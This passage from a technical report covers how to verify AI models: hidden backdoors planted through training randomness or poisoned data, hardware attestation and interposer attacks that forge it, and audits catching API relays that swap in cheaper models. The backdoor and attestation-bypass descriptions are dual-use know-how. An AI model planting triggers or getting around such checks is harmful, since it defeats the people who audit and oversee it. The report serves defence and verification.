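where *x* is the input, the trainer draws the vectors *g*<sub>*i*</sub> at random, and training sets only the weights *w*<sub>*i*</sub>. A dishonest trainer picks a secret vector *k* and draws each *g*<sub>*i*</sub> so that *g*<sub>*i*</sub>·*k* is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding *k* to any input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign, so the answer reverses too. Telling these vectors from honest random ones would mean solving a lattice problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible. A similar result for another simple network rests on a different hardness assumption.

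The trainer in this example follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Proof that the training ran correctly would therefore expose the backdoor only if it also covered where those numbers came from. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers, or that several servers generate them jointly. OPEN-1B's method computes all random numbers from a short seed with a public formula, which would also leave a trainer little room to plant a pattern, especially if someone else chose the seed.

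Training a modern language model changes all of its many layers. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor hidden in the starting values would survive this. They did show that the signature backdoor can survive further training, by describing how to build a network that gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves unchanged. But verified training would expose this backdoor, because the published weights wouldn't match those from the replayed run.

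They also propose a defence that needs no detection. It adds random noise to several copies of each input and averages the model's answers, which cancels any trigger much smaller than the noise. But a trainer who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger, and more noise makes the model less accurate.

Most backdoor attacks on language models use poisoned training data, and the theoretical results for these attacks are more favorable to defenders. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who teaches a model a secret trigger rule only through the labels on training examples. If training can install the rule from a given number of examples, a defender with the model's training procedure and as many labelled examples can learn the rule too. A rule that is too hard to learn therefore can't be installed this way. In tests on four language models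 of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the rules that the attacker could install were also recoverable. A rule built on a hard cryptographic problem could be neither installed nor recovered.

The theorem doesn't cover Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors, which enter through the random numbers or the weights. Verified training with outside randomness would close those two routes, but an attacker could still plant a backdoor through the training data. Even for that route, Kaneko excludes training inputs that the attacker has tailored to a secret key. The defender also needs examples that trigger the backdoor, which usually come from deliberate attack testing or from an investigation after someone has used the backdoor.

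## Hardware that reports what code and model it runs

The checks on model files suit someone who has the files. A hospital that rents a cloud machine to run its letter-summarising model can't see what the machine has loaded and may not want to rely on the cloud company's assurance. Remote attestation instead gives the hospital a signed report from the machine's trusted execution environment (TEE).

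The report is useful because the TEE also encrypts the memory of the software that the report describes. Cloud companies mostly offer TEEs that cover a whole virtual machine, using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The hypervisor, the program that shares one physical machine among several customers, can start and stop such a virtual machine but shouldn't be able to read its memory. Intel's older SGX protects a single program.

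### From a key in the chip to a released key

Suppose the hospital stores its model's weights in encrypted form and wants to release the decryption key only to a machine that runs the right software. Details differ between chips, but the procedure goes roughly like this:

1. At the factory, the chip maker builds a secret into each processor. It also issues a certificate for the signing key that the processor derives from this secret.
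2. As the protected software loads, trusted hardware or firmware hashes each component before it runs and adds the hash to a running total. If *c*<sub>*i*</sub> is the next component, the new total is *M*<sub>*i*</sub> = H(*M*<sub>*i*−1</sub>, H(*c*<sub>*i*</sub>)). The final value, called the measurement, depends on every component and on their order.
3. The hospital's verifier, a program on its own premises, sends the virtual machine a fresh random number.
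4. The virtual machine creates a new pair of keys and requests a report from the processor. The processor signs the measurement, the random number, a hash of the new public key and some settings.
5. The verifier follows the certificates back to the chip maker's root key and compares the report with the values it expects.
6. If everything matches, the verifier encrypts the decryption key with the virtual machine's new public key and sends it. Only the holder of the matching private key can open it.

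The random number prevents the operator from replaying a report made before somebody changed the software. The hash of the public key is meant to stop the operator from showing the hospital one machine's report and getting the hospital to encrypt data for another machine.

A report might look like this, with made-up values:

| Field | In the report | What the hospital expects |
|---|---|---|
| Random number | 5d09… | 5d09… |
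| Measurement | a41c… | a41c… |
| Processor firmware | Version 12 | Version 12 or later |
| Debug mode | On | Off |

Every byte of the software is correct, but somebody has started the virtual machine in debug mode, which lets the host read its memory, so the verifier withholds the key.

The hospital also needs a reliable source for the expected values, which change with every update. Attestation can also fail for harmless reasons. NVIDIA warns that some of its Hopper GPUs can fail attestation after a repair permanently switches off a faulty memory channel, because older drivers don't recognise the new hardware measurement. Too many such false alarms could lead operators to ignore real ones.

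A match shows which software started, but not whether that software has bugs. An intruder who exploits a bug after startup doesn't change the measurement of the startup code.

### Adding the GPU and the weights

Large models run mostly on GPUs, which have their own TEEs. According to Intel, a customer would need to use two attestation services, one for the processor and one for the GPU. Intel and NVIDIA therefore offer a joint check for machines that combine TDX processors with NVIDIA H100 GPUs.

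The virtual machine starts in the processor's TEE and sets up an encrypted connection to the GPU. Before sending the GPU any data, it obtains the GPU's signed report and checks that the GPU is genuine and in its protected mode. The hospital's verifier can check both the processor's and the GPU's reports, but it also needs evidence that they come from the same computer. That evidence depends on the software in the virtual machine, so the GPU's protection is no stronger than the processor's.

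The startup measurement often leaves out the weights, because the virtual machine loads them later from a separate disk. A designer can include them in the measured system image, or write their expected hash into the serving program so that the program's measurement also determines which model it will accept. Alternatively, the program can hash the weights as it loads them and put the result in a field of the report reserved for data from the software. This last method works only if the verifier knows that the measured program reports the true hash of the weights it loads.

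If the hash matches, the hospital knows that the machine has loaded the hospital's own model. A chatbot's users rarely have the provider's weights, so they could use the hash to check that the model was the same as yesterday's but would learn little about what it was. For that, they would need a statement containing the same hash, signed by the model's maker or by someone who had tested the model. Linking a particular answer to the model also requires a signature on that answer.

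Outsiders know less about the GPU's side than about the processor's. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) worked out how the system operates from scattered documents and experiments, and speculated about the parts experiments couldn't reach. The only open-source component was the kernel module, the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a later security study, also calls the system proprietary and difficult to inspect. A customer can verify that a GPU runs the firmware NVIDIA approved, but can't verify what all of that firmware does.

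### What the protection costs

Suppliers say the slowdown is small but don't give the measurements a buyer would want. In *Verifiable, private AI*, Lugani and Narjala (2026) announced confidential machines on Google Cloud with NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs and promised "minimal performance impact", but named no model, workload or percentage. Google claims a "near-zero" penalty for the TPU 8tx, a system built on its own AI chips, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, which adds that key security details are still unpublished.

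Much of the overhead comes from encrypting data sent between the processor and the GPU, so it grows with the amount of data a job moves. A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes, which would take 28 seconds to load over an encrypted link carrying 5 gigabytes per second. A prompt of 2,000 tokens at four bytes each is 8 kilobytes, which the same link would carry in about two millionths of a second, plus a fixed delay for each transfer.

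A chatbot that loads its model once and keeps it in the GPU's memory should therefore lose little speed. A service that keeps swapping models, or moves parts of a long conversation in and out of the GPU, would be slowed by each transfer. Small models may also lose proportionately more speed, because their answers take less time to compute and the fixed delays make up a larger share of the total. A buyer would have to test its own workload, since "minimal" could be accurate for the first service but wrong for the others.

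### Apple's public log of server software

Some iPhone features need a larger model than the phone can run. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the phone sends requests for these features to servers built with Apple's own chips. The phone first checks each server's certificate and measurement, and it encrypts the request only for servers whose measurement matches a software release in a public transparency log like Sigstore's. The model files have the same integrity protection as the code.

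The servers have no remote login and no general-purpose logging, so Apple's staff have no ordinary way to read a request while fixing a fault. Each server deletes a user's data after returning the answer. It also changes the encryption keys for its data storage at every restart, which makes any data left there unreadable.

Apple assumes that a skilled attacker may get physical access to a server, so it tries to prevent the attacker from using that server to spy on a chosen person. Each request carries a single-use credential instead of the user's identity, and a relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address. A load balancer selects a small group of servers without knowing who sent the request. An attacker with one server would therefore see only a small, roughly random share of requests.

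Outsiders can inspect much of this. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for downloading the software releases, checking the log's consistency and booting a release on a Mac. Researchers can also modify the software and run it with demonstration models. But Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software, so phones might rely on a release for weeks before anyone outside could examine it. Apple couldn't quietly remove the log entry afterwards, so a malicious release would at least leave evidence.

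Users still have to trust Apple to certify only genuine servers. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security company's review, points out that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys, which limits what attestation can guarantee to users. If Apple certified a machine that only imitated one of its servers, a phone could not independently detect this. As part of its response, Apple photographs the components at high resolution before sealing each server, has several teams cross-check the records, and has an outside observer monitor the process.

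### Google's chain of internal checks

Google launched a similar service in November 2025. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a design in which the user's device makes an encrypted connection to a first server, which runs in an AMD TEE, and checks its attestation. The first server then checks the servers behind it, and so on until the request reaches the TPUs, which are Google's AI chips. The device never checks the TPUs itself. The TPUs also lacked a standard TEE, though Google called them a "hardened" platform with comparable protection.

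Google checked each server against its own internal reference values. It published hashes of the server programs in a ledger before running the programs, and the security firm NCC Group audited the design. An outsider could therefore notice that a program had changed, but couldn't tell from the hash what had changed. At launch this was a weaker check than Apple's. Google promised to let experts inspect the attestation evidence and to make more of the code and binaries available in later releases.

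Google's design, like Apple's, discards the user's data at the end of a session. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, reports that Google intends to add server-side storage so that an assistant can remember things across devices. Attackers would then have a lasting store of personal data to target, and Google would need to protect its keys through every software update.

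### Renting a confidential GPU

A company that rents a confidential GPU machine supplies the software, so unlike a phone user, it can work out the expected measurement. It can also choose who checks the report. For Confidential Space, a Google Cloud product for analysing data from several organisations, Lugani and Narjala describe an option to have Intel verify the environment before anyone releases an encryption key, so Google doesn't have to vouch for its own machines.

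Google also released tools that encrypt a prompt on the user's device and decrypt it only inside the TEE. With these, the hospital's doctors could send letters to the rented machine without exposing them to the network equipment in between. Patients could check the arrangement only if the hospital published its software, as Apple does. Doctors and patients would still rely on the chip makers' firmware and on anyone who can enter the server room.

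### Attacks through the host's software

The main selling point of these TEEs is protection from the cloud company's own administrators. In 2026, researchers broke this protection twice on AMD's processors without touching the hardware.

Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes the first attack, from ETH Zurich. A malicious host used the motherboard's startup firmware, which AMD's security model treats as untrusted, to interfere with the routing of memory traffic inside the processor. The processor never set up the table that controls access to protected memory but reported that it had. The host could then read and change a customer's memory or forge attestation reports. The attack worked every time, and AMD has issued firmware updates.

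XCA's *Mior* (2026), published in September, reached much the same result by changing the routing in a different way. The maker can repair flaws like these if it can change the firmware, and a verifier can refuse machines that haven't installed the repair. The report should therefore include the firmware version, although this helps only after somebody has discovered the flaw.

An administrator may also learn something without breaking the encryption, by watching side effects such as a program's patterns of processor use. AMD's *SNPeek* responds to a toolkit that records such side effects on SEV-SNP machines. AMD considers the techniques known and outside the protections it promises for SEV-SNP, though its Zen 5 processors have features that hide some of the information.

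### Attacks on the memory itself

An attacker who can open the server can fit a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and the memory modules to intercept the TEE's data as it travels between them. Encryption should make that data useless to the attacker. But Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain in *TEE.fail* that Intel weakened the design when it moved SGX from PCs to servers, so that it could protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

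Two of the weaknesses matter here. The encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always looks the same, and an observer can recognise a repeated value without knowing the key. The processor also can't tell whether the data it reads back is the latest version or an old one. Researchers have published four attacks that use interposers to exploit gaps of this kind:

| Attack | Memory type | What the interposer does | What the attacker gains |
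|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Records encrypted traffic | SGX secrets, including attestation keys |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Redirects memory addresses | Reading and writing of SGX-protected memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Records encrypted traffic | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Discards writes | Reading of TDX memory and forged TDX reports, with a more limited effect on AMD |

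All four attacks are cheap. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the WireTap and Battering RAM devices between $50 and $1,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand equipment for under $1,000, though earlier work had priced such a set-up at about $170,000. The attackers also need control of the server's software, which the company running the machine already has.

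TEE.fail did the most damage to attestation. Chuang and colleagues extracted the key used to authenticate an Intel processor from a machine whose status was fully up to date. With that key they could sign any report and present it from an unprotected computer. They also passed off another computer's NVIDIA report as their own, and ran a language model's chat interface outside any TEE while still passing NVIDIA's attestation. The hospital's verifier would have accepted such a machine and sent it the key to the weights. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that GPU attestation failed because it relies on the processor's virtual machine as its anchor.

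The DDRop attack needs less equipment on site. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer that uses $159 of parts and takes minutes to install, after which the attacker works entirely in software. The device drops memory writes chosen by the attacker, so the processor keeps using the old contents. On TDX, the researchers switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory and restored everything, leaving the victim's attestation status unchanged. They also gave their own rogue virtual machine the measurement of a trusted one, and the processor signed it. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that this was the first interposer attack to both read and alter data on an up-to-date TDX system.

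### The manufacturers' replies

Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying its memory encryption was never meant to withstand an attacker with physical access, a limit it had stated in 2021. It declined to list the attacks in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, but suggested a stronger mode, cryptographic integrity, as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that this mode stops DDRop from switching a victim into debug mode but does not stop it from forging the attacker's own report.

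Intel kept that position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it had no plans for a fix either, for the same reason. Both companies also placed DDRop outside their threat models, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

A fix may not be available. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the encryption in existing processors with an update. AMD has sometimes released fixes where it could. In December 2025, it released updates for another attack that needs physical access, described in AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, although it considers the attack out of scope.

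The makers did state the limit, but customers hear that confidential computing protects data "even from the cloud provider", which has physical access to the servers. De Meulemeester and colleagues mention rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and access compelled by the police as ways to get an interposer into a server. At a large cloud company, an attacker would have to get past guards and colleagues. The risk is much greater in some blockchain networks, where anyone can join with a machine at home if it produces a valid report, because the person with the strongest motive to cheat also has physical access to the machine.

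### Checking which machine, and where it is

An attestation report identifies a machine's software but gives little information about where the machine is or who has physical access to it. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found a related weakness. An attacker could divert a connection so that the user verified a genuine server but encrypted data for a compromised one. The team tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The affected systems included Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp.

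Chuang and colleagues therefore favour checks on location, or a list of individual processors known to be in secure buildings. Intel similarly suggests that owners identify the platform certificates they hold, so that customers can tell whose machine they are using. A key stolen from a processor elsewhere would then be useless because that processor wouldn't be on the list, but an interposer inside a data centre with listed processors would still work.

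In June 2026, Apple began to extend Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, on machines with Intel TDX processors and NVIDIA GPUs. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the company keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the service and requires attestation from at least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data. Forging Intel's report alone therefore shouldn't be enough. But one of the available vendors is Google, through its Titan security chip. If the second signature comes from Titan, it protects users against an outsider who has broken TDX but much less against Google itself. Apple said the full set of protections would arrive gradually over the summer.

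For the hospital, attestation on a fully patched machine should stop a thief who has stolen a cloud administrator's password, or an administrator curious about a patient, because neither can log in to the virtual machine or read its memory directly. It won't stop an intruder who exploits a bug in the hospital's own serving program, and it may not stop a technician who can open the server and also controls its software. To protect against the technician, the hospital can accept only listed processors in data centres it has reason to trust, but it then depends on the cloud company's guards and its contract with the company.

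## Checking which model produced an answer

Attestation suits a hospital that rents its own machine and loads its own model. Most customers instead send prompts to a provider's API (the interface that lets programs use a model) and pay by the token. The provider can save money by answering some prompts with a smaller or more heavily quantized model, and the customer may not notice anything wrong with the text.

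Resellers, known as relays or gateways, have the same temptation and often less to lose. People use them because they are cheaper, accept more kinds of payment, or work in countries where the official service doesn't. A relay decrypts each prompt, forwards it to any model it chooses and passes back the answer, so it can read and change both. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes a relay that pooled accounts with free trial credit to sell access to Anthropic's models at 5% to 15% of the official price. Researchers at the security company Okta who investigated it warn that such services may advertise a leading model and deliver a cheaper one.

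Providers can also serve a model incorrectly by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that stopped its servers from choosing the most likely next token. The bug went unnoticed for weeks, and Claude sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts.

### What audits of real services found

The latest audit, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), covers 20 relays that sell access to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. For each model, Wu, Zhao and colleagues chose 25 questions that the real model usually answers correctly and cheaper models often miss. They asked each question five times and compared the relay's score with that of the official API. Seven of the ten relays that undercut the official price scored significantly lower than the official API on at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged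 the same or more. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07). At one of the cheaper relays, the model sold as Claude Opus 5 answered correctly 70% of the time, compared with 99% through the official API.

After 11 to 18 days, the researchers retested 35 combinations of relay and model, and seven gained or lost a flag. Six relays failed both times. A single test therefore doesn't reliably show how a relay will behave next month.

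A low score doesn't prove that the relay used another model, because the relay could have added instructions or cut the model's reasoning effort. A relay might also score well while using another model for some answers. To measure how often the test catches this, Wu and colleagues mixed answers from cheaper models into the official ones. The test flagged the mixture 94% of the time when Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied 10% of the answers sold as Opus 5, but only 4% of the time when GPT-6 Luna supplied a quarter of the answers sold as Astra. These rates are probably optimistic, because the researchers had picked the questions using the same cheaper models.

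Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests, and account balances at one of them showed that customers paid for the extra tokens. Either a long hidden prompt or false accounting would explain the difference. Four relays returned tool calls when the request had turned tools off, which could be dangerous if the customer's program ran them without checking.

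In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on answers from 24 models' official APIs, then used them to label answers from ten gateways by model. The classifiers attributed 97% of the official GPT-5 answers to GPT-5. At the nine gateways that sold GPT-5, that share ranged from 13% to 97%. One gateway also charged 63% more for GPT-4o than its own price list and usage figures implied.

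*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 unofficial services used in 187 research papers, whose results may describe a different model from the one they name. The researchers tested eight models at three of the services, and 11 of the 24 combinations failed a fingerprint test, which matches answers to known models. At two services, the answers sold as "GPT-5" most closely matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model. In four of the 11 failures, however, the closest match was larger or newer than the advertised model. Cost-cutting doesn't easily explain these cases, and some may be test errors.

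By contrast, the fingerprint test correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three services, but the model scored about 37% on a medical exam at each of them, compared with 84% officially. Zhang and colleagues couldn't establish why. Checking only the model's identity would not have revealed the drop.

None of these audits sampled services at random, so they can't show how common substitution is across the market.

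### Signed responses

A simple defence against a dishonest relay is for the company that runs the model to sign its answers. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes a way to add this to existing APIs without changing how they otherwise work:

1. The customer's program asks for a signed answer and includes a random number. It can mark the signature as required, in which case a service that can't provide one must return an error.
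2. The provider puts the request, including the name of the model, into a standard form and hashes it.
3. The provider hashes the answer.
4. It signs both hashes together. The customer recomputes them from the request it sent and the answer it received, then checks the signature with the provider's public key.

Many services send an answer piece by piece as the model writes it. AEX combines the pieces into a running hash, as attestation does with a machine's software, but starts from the hash of the request. The provider signs the final hash. If anyone drops, alters or reorders a piece, the hash the customer computes won't match the signed one.

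Suppose a customer asks a relay for Opus 5, but the relay sends the prompt to Haiku 4.5. If Anthropic used AEX, its signature would cover a request that named Haiku, so the customer's check would fail. The check would also fail if the relay had added a hidden prompt. Some intermediaries have good reasons to change a request, so AEX lets them sign a receipt for each change, which the customer can accept or refuse.

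The signature doesn't prove what the provider computed. A provider that quietly runs a smaller model under the advertised name can sign the answer as usual, and every check will pass. Guan acknowledges that AEX doesn't establish which weights ran or whether the provider added hidden instructions. AEX is also only a prototype so far, and providers would have to adopt it before customers could get the signatures they need.

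Anthropic already signs Claude's reasoning so that it can detect alterations. When Claude reasons before answering, the API returns the reasoning in signed blocks, and the customer's program sends them back in later requests so that Claude can continue from them. Customers can't check the signature themselves or use it to identify which weights produced the reasoning.

### Comparing answers with a reference model

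Customers can run statistical tests without the provider's help. One approach relies on models being bad at choosing randomly. If a customer asks a model a hundred times for a random number from 1 to 10, it might return 7 in 70 of its answers, while another model returns it in 35. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a check that collects one-token answers to several prompts from a trusted copy of the model and from the service, then accepts the service's claim about which model it runs if the average distance between the two sets of answer frequencies is below a threshold.

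Such tests can work with only a few hundred requests. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao (2026) uses five prompts and 250 requests per audit, and reports high detection rates when one of 16 models completely replaced another. But changing a model's settings sometimes made the test reject it even though the weights were the same. This is a serious problem because honest providers choose different settings. They may add a default system prompt, discourage repetition, or use another temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens.

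Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, deal with this for models whose weights are public. The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts and runs the answers through its own copy of the model, to see how surprising the model finds each one. The surprise of a token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave it, so a token with a probability of 50% scores 0.7 and one with 1% scores 4.6. The score of a whole answer is

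*z* = Σ(*s*<sub>*t*</sub> − *H*<sub>*t*</sub>) / √(Σσ<sub>*t*</sub><sup>2</sup>)

where *s*<sub>*t*</sub> is the surprise of token *t*, *H*<sub>*t*</sub> is the average surprise the model expects at that point, and σ<sub>*t*</sub><sup>2</sup> is its variance. An honest answer should score near zero.

A provider's settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the auditor looks for the temperature at which the scores balance around zero, which removes most of the shift. Answers from a substitute model still stand out because they contain tokens that the real model would rarely choose at any reasonable temperature. The auditor counts the answers that score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than the real model produces under 16 to 19 plausible configurations.

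On 26 apparently honest services, the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%, and each audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges. The detection rate depended heavily on the substitute. This table shows how often the test noticed that another model had written 10% of the answers sold as Qwen3.8-27B:

| Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |
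| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from a third-party host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's platform | 42% | 0% |

In the last case, the rate on long answers never rose above 7%, even with twice as many requests or a quarter of the answers replaced. Two older tests did worse. When Mei and colleagues calibrated them to tolerate the same range of honest settings, neither detected any of the 10% substitutions tried. Services with 4-bit weights also passed the newer test almost every time on short answers, so it gives little protection to someone who pays for full precision.

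Customers who use closed models can compare a relay with the official API, but they have to allow for errors in the test. Zhang and colleagues set up six services whose true models they knew. The fingerprint test from their audit wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. A test that compares the overall distribution of answers missed 19% of substitutions.

A provider may also cheat the test by recognising its questions and sending only those to the real model, which is easier if every auditor uses the same published list. Wu and colleagues cite GhostPrint, a method for training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint. A provider is also harder to catch if it replaces only some answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this dilution and describes a test that calculates how many requests an audit needs. The test can also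 estimate the share of answers replaced if it has the substitute model on file.

### Re-running a sample of answers

An auditor who has the weights can check individual answers much more closely with a little help from the provider. Rerunning the prompt and comparing the text often fails even when the provider is honest, because rounding differences can change the output.

Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because each small addition is lost, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. In a busy data centre, the order can depend on the type of GPU and on how many other customers' prompts it is processing at the same time. A tiny difference may change which of two tokens the model picks, and everything after that token can then change. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which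 Qwen3-235B was sent one prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, even though it always took the most likely token.

The auditor can avoid this by feeding the provider's finished answer into the model instead of generating a new one, so that one differing token can't change the text after it. This is also often three to five times faster than generating an answer, because the model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once.

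Some methods compare activations, the numbers that a model computes while producing its answer. In TOPLOC, the provider records the 128 largest values from the last hidden layer and packs them into a polynomial to save space. The auditor recomputes them and allows for small differences. Karvonen and colleagues propose Activation-DiFR, in which the provider and the auditor multiply the activations by the same random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers. Activation-DiFR could detect 4-bit quantization almost perfectly from two tokens, and needed 25% to 75% less data than earlier methods.

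Activation fingerprints show that somebody ran the text through the right model, but not that the model wrote it. A provider could insert an advertisement into an answer, run the result through the model and send valid fingerprints. This would not save the provider money, because it would still have to run the full model.

Token-DiFR, from the same paper, also checks how the provider chose each token. Many systems make this choice by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total:

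token = the *i* that maximises ℓ<sub>*i*</sub> + *T* · *g*<sub>*i*</sub>

Here ℓ<sub>*i*</sub> is the model's score for candidate *i*, *T* is the temperature, and the *g*<sub>*i*</sub> are random numbers that the software computes from a starting value, the seed. If the provider shares the seed, the auditor can compute the same totals. Suppose they come to 7.31 for "cold", 7.29 for "chilly" and 3.10 for "purple". An honest provider would normally return "cold". Rounding could explain an answer of "chilly", whose total is only 0.02 lower, but not "purple", whose total is 4.21 lower.

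In tests on three models with up to 30 billion parameters, over 98% of tokens from honestly run models matched exactly. The method detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory of the conversation at lower precision, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The method also withstood an attack that defeated a simpler method, in which the attacker ran a quantized model and adjusted its temperature until its answers looked normal on average. Adjusting the temperature didn't make the individual token choices match the seed.

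Both sides need to follow exactly the same procedure. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives an example from Ollama. When only one candidate token is left after filtering, Ollama picks it without drawing a random number. If an auditor's software draws one anyway, its random numbers will no longer match Ollama's for later tokens. Customers of open models can avoid needing the seed by requesting a temperature of zero, which removes the random draw.

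For closed models, usually only the provider being audited has the weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a partial solution. The provider commits to its weights and to every activation from a run, then reveals only the values along certain paths through the network, which the customer checks against the commitments. With Llama-2-7B, committing to the activations took 5.8 milliseconds and the check took 12 milliseconds. Each audit required about 3.4 megabytes of data and disclosed some of the weights, so a provider might be unwilling to undergo thousands of audits.

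Re-running every answer would roughly defeat the purpose of paying someone else to run the model, so auditors take a sample. The odds work as they do for spot checks of a training run. If a provider substitutes a fraction *f* of its answers and the auditor checks *k* at random, the chance of catching at least one substitution is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>

To be 95% sure of catching a provider that cheats on a fraction *f* of its answers, the auditor needs about 3/*f* checks, which is 300 if *f* is 1% and 3,000 if *f* is 0.1%.

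The formula assumes that an audit always detects a substituted answer. If it detects only half of them, the auditor needs twice as many audits. As with training records, the provider must also hand everything over before it learns what the auditor will check. The 95% applies to the provider's record as a whole. A patient whose one important answer came from the wrong model has little protection, because the auditor will probably never check that answer.

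### Zero-knowledge proofs of an answer

With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider can show that a particular answer came from particular weights without revealing them. The customer needs neither the weights nor a GPU. It works like this:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights. Like a hash, this is a short value that fixes the weights, but its mathematical form also lets the provider prove things about them while keeping them secret.
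2. It expresses the model as an arithmetic circuit, a fixed list of additions and multiplications on whole numbers. For other operations, such as the exponentials that models use to turn scores into probabilities, it uses lookup tables.
3. It runs the model on the customer's prompt and computes a proof that the circuit, with the committed weights, turns this prompt into this answer.
4. The customer checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the answer.

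Some computations can be checked without repeating them. In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test that does this for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's computation.

Suppose a provider claims that *A* × *B* = *C*, where all three are square grids of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers. Computing the product in the ordinary way takes 4,096<sup>3</sup>, or about 69 billion, multiplications. The customer instead picks a random list of 4,096 numbers, *r*, and checks whether

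*A*(*B r*) = *C r*

Multiplying a grid by a list takes 4,096<sup>2</sup> multiplications. The customer does this three times, for a total of about 50 million, which is less than a thousandth of the work.

A small example shows why the check catches errors. Suppose *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the provider claims the last number is 51. The customer picks *r* = (1, 2). Then *B r* = (17, 23) and *A*(*B r*) = (63, 143), while the false product times *r* gives (63, 145), so the claim fails. Picking *r* = (1, 0) would have missed the error, so the customer must pick the numbers in *r* at random from a large range, and only after the provider has committed to its result.

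This version requires the customer to have all three grids, including the weights. Proof systems use a similar idea when the numbers are hidden. A series of random challenges reduces the claim about a whole grid to a claim about a few values, and the provider then uses its commitment to prove that smaller claim.

A proof described as "zero-knowledge" doesn't always hide the model's weights. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that people in the blockchain industry often use the term for any proof that is short and quick to check.

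### What the proofs cost

Proofs take far longer than the answers themselves. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) timed a prover called DeepProve on GPT-2, a model from 2019, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* timed zkLLM on a larger one. The 13-billion-parameter result comes from Liang and colleagues, whose proofs of test scores rest on the same kind of computation. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, went up to 70 billion parameters by proving only part of the run. All of these ran on different hardware, so the times give only a rough idea of the trend:

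| System | Model | What the proof covers | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large | One run on 16 tokens | 526 seconds |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | One run | 388 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | A 13-billion-parameter model | Main operations of a run on 512 tokens | 131 seconds |
| Sampled Layerwise Proofs | Llama-2-70B | 5 of the run's 163 parts | 1,259 seconds |

The customer's side is easier. The zkLLM proof was 183 kilobytes and took 2.4 seconds to check. The 70B proof was about 4.6 megabytes and took 46 seconds.

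Proving time rises more slowly than model size. When Liang and colleagues moved from a model with 125 million parameters to one about 104 times as large, proving took only 8.3 times as long. Proving time also rises more slowly than text length, at least for short texts. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, going from 4 to 32 tokens multiplied the time by about 1.8.

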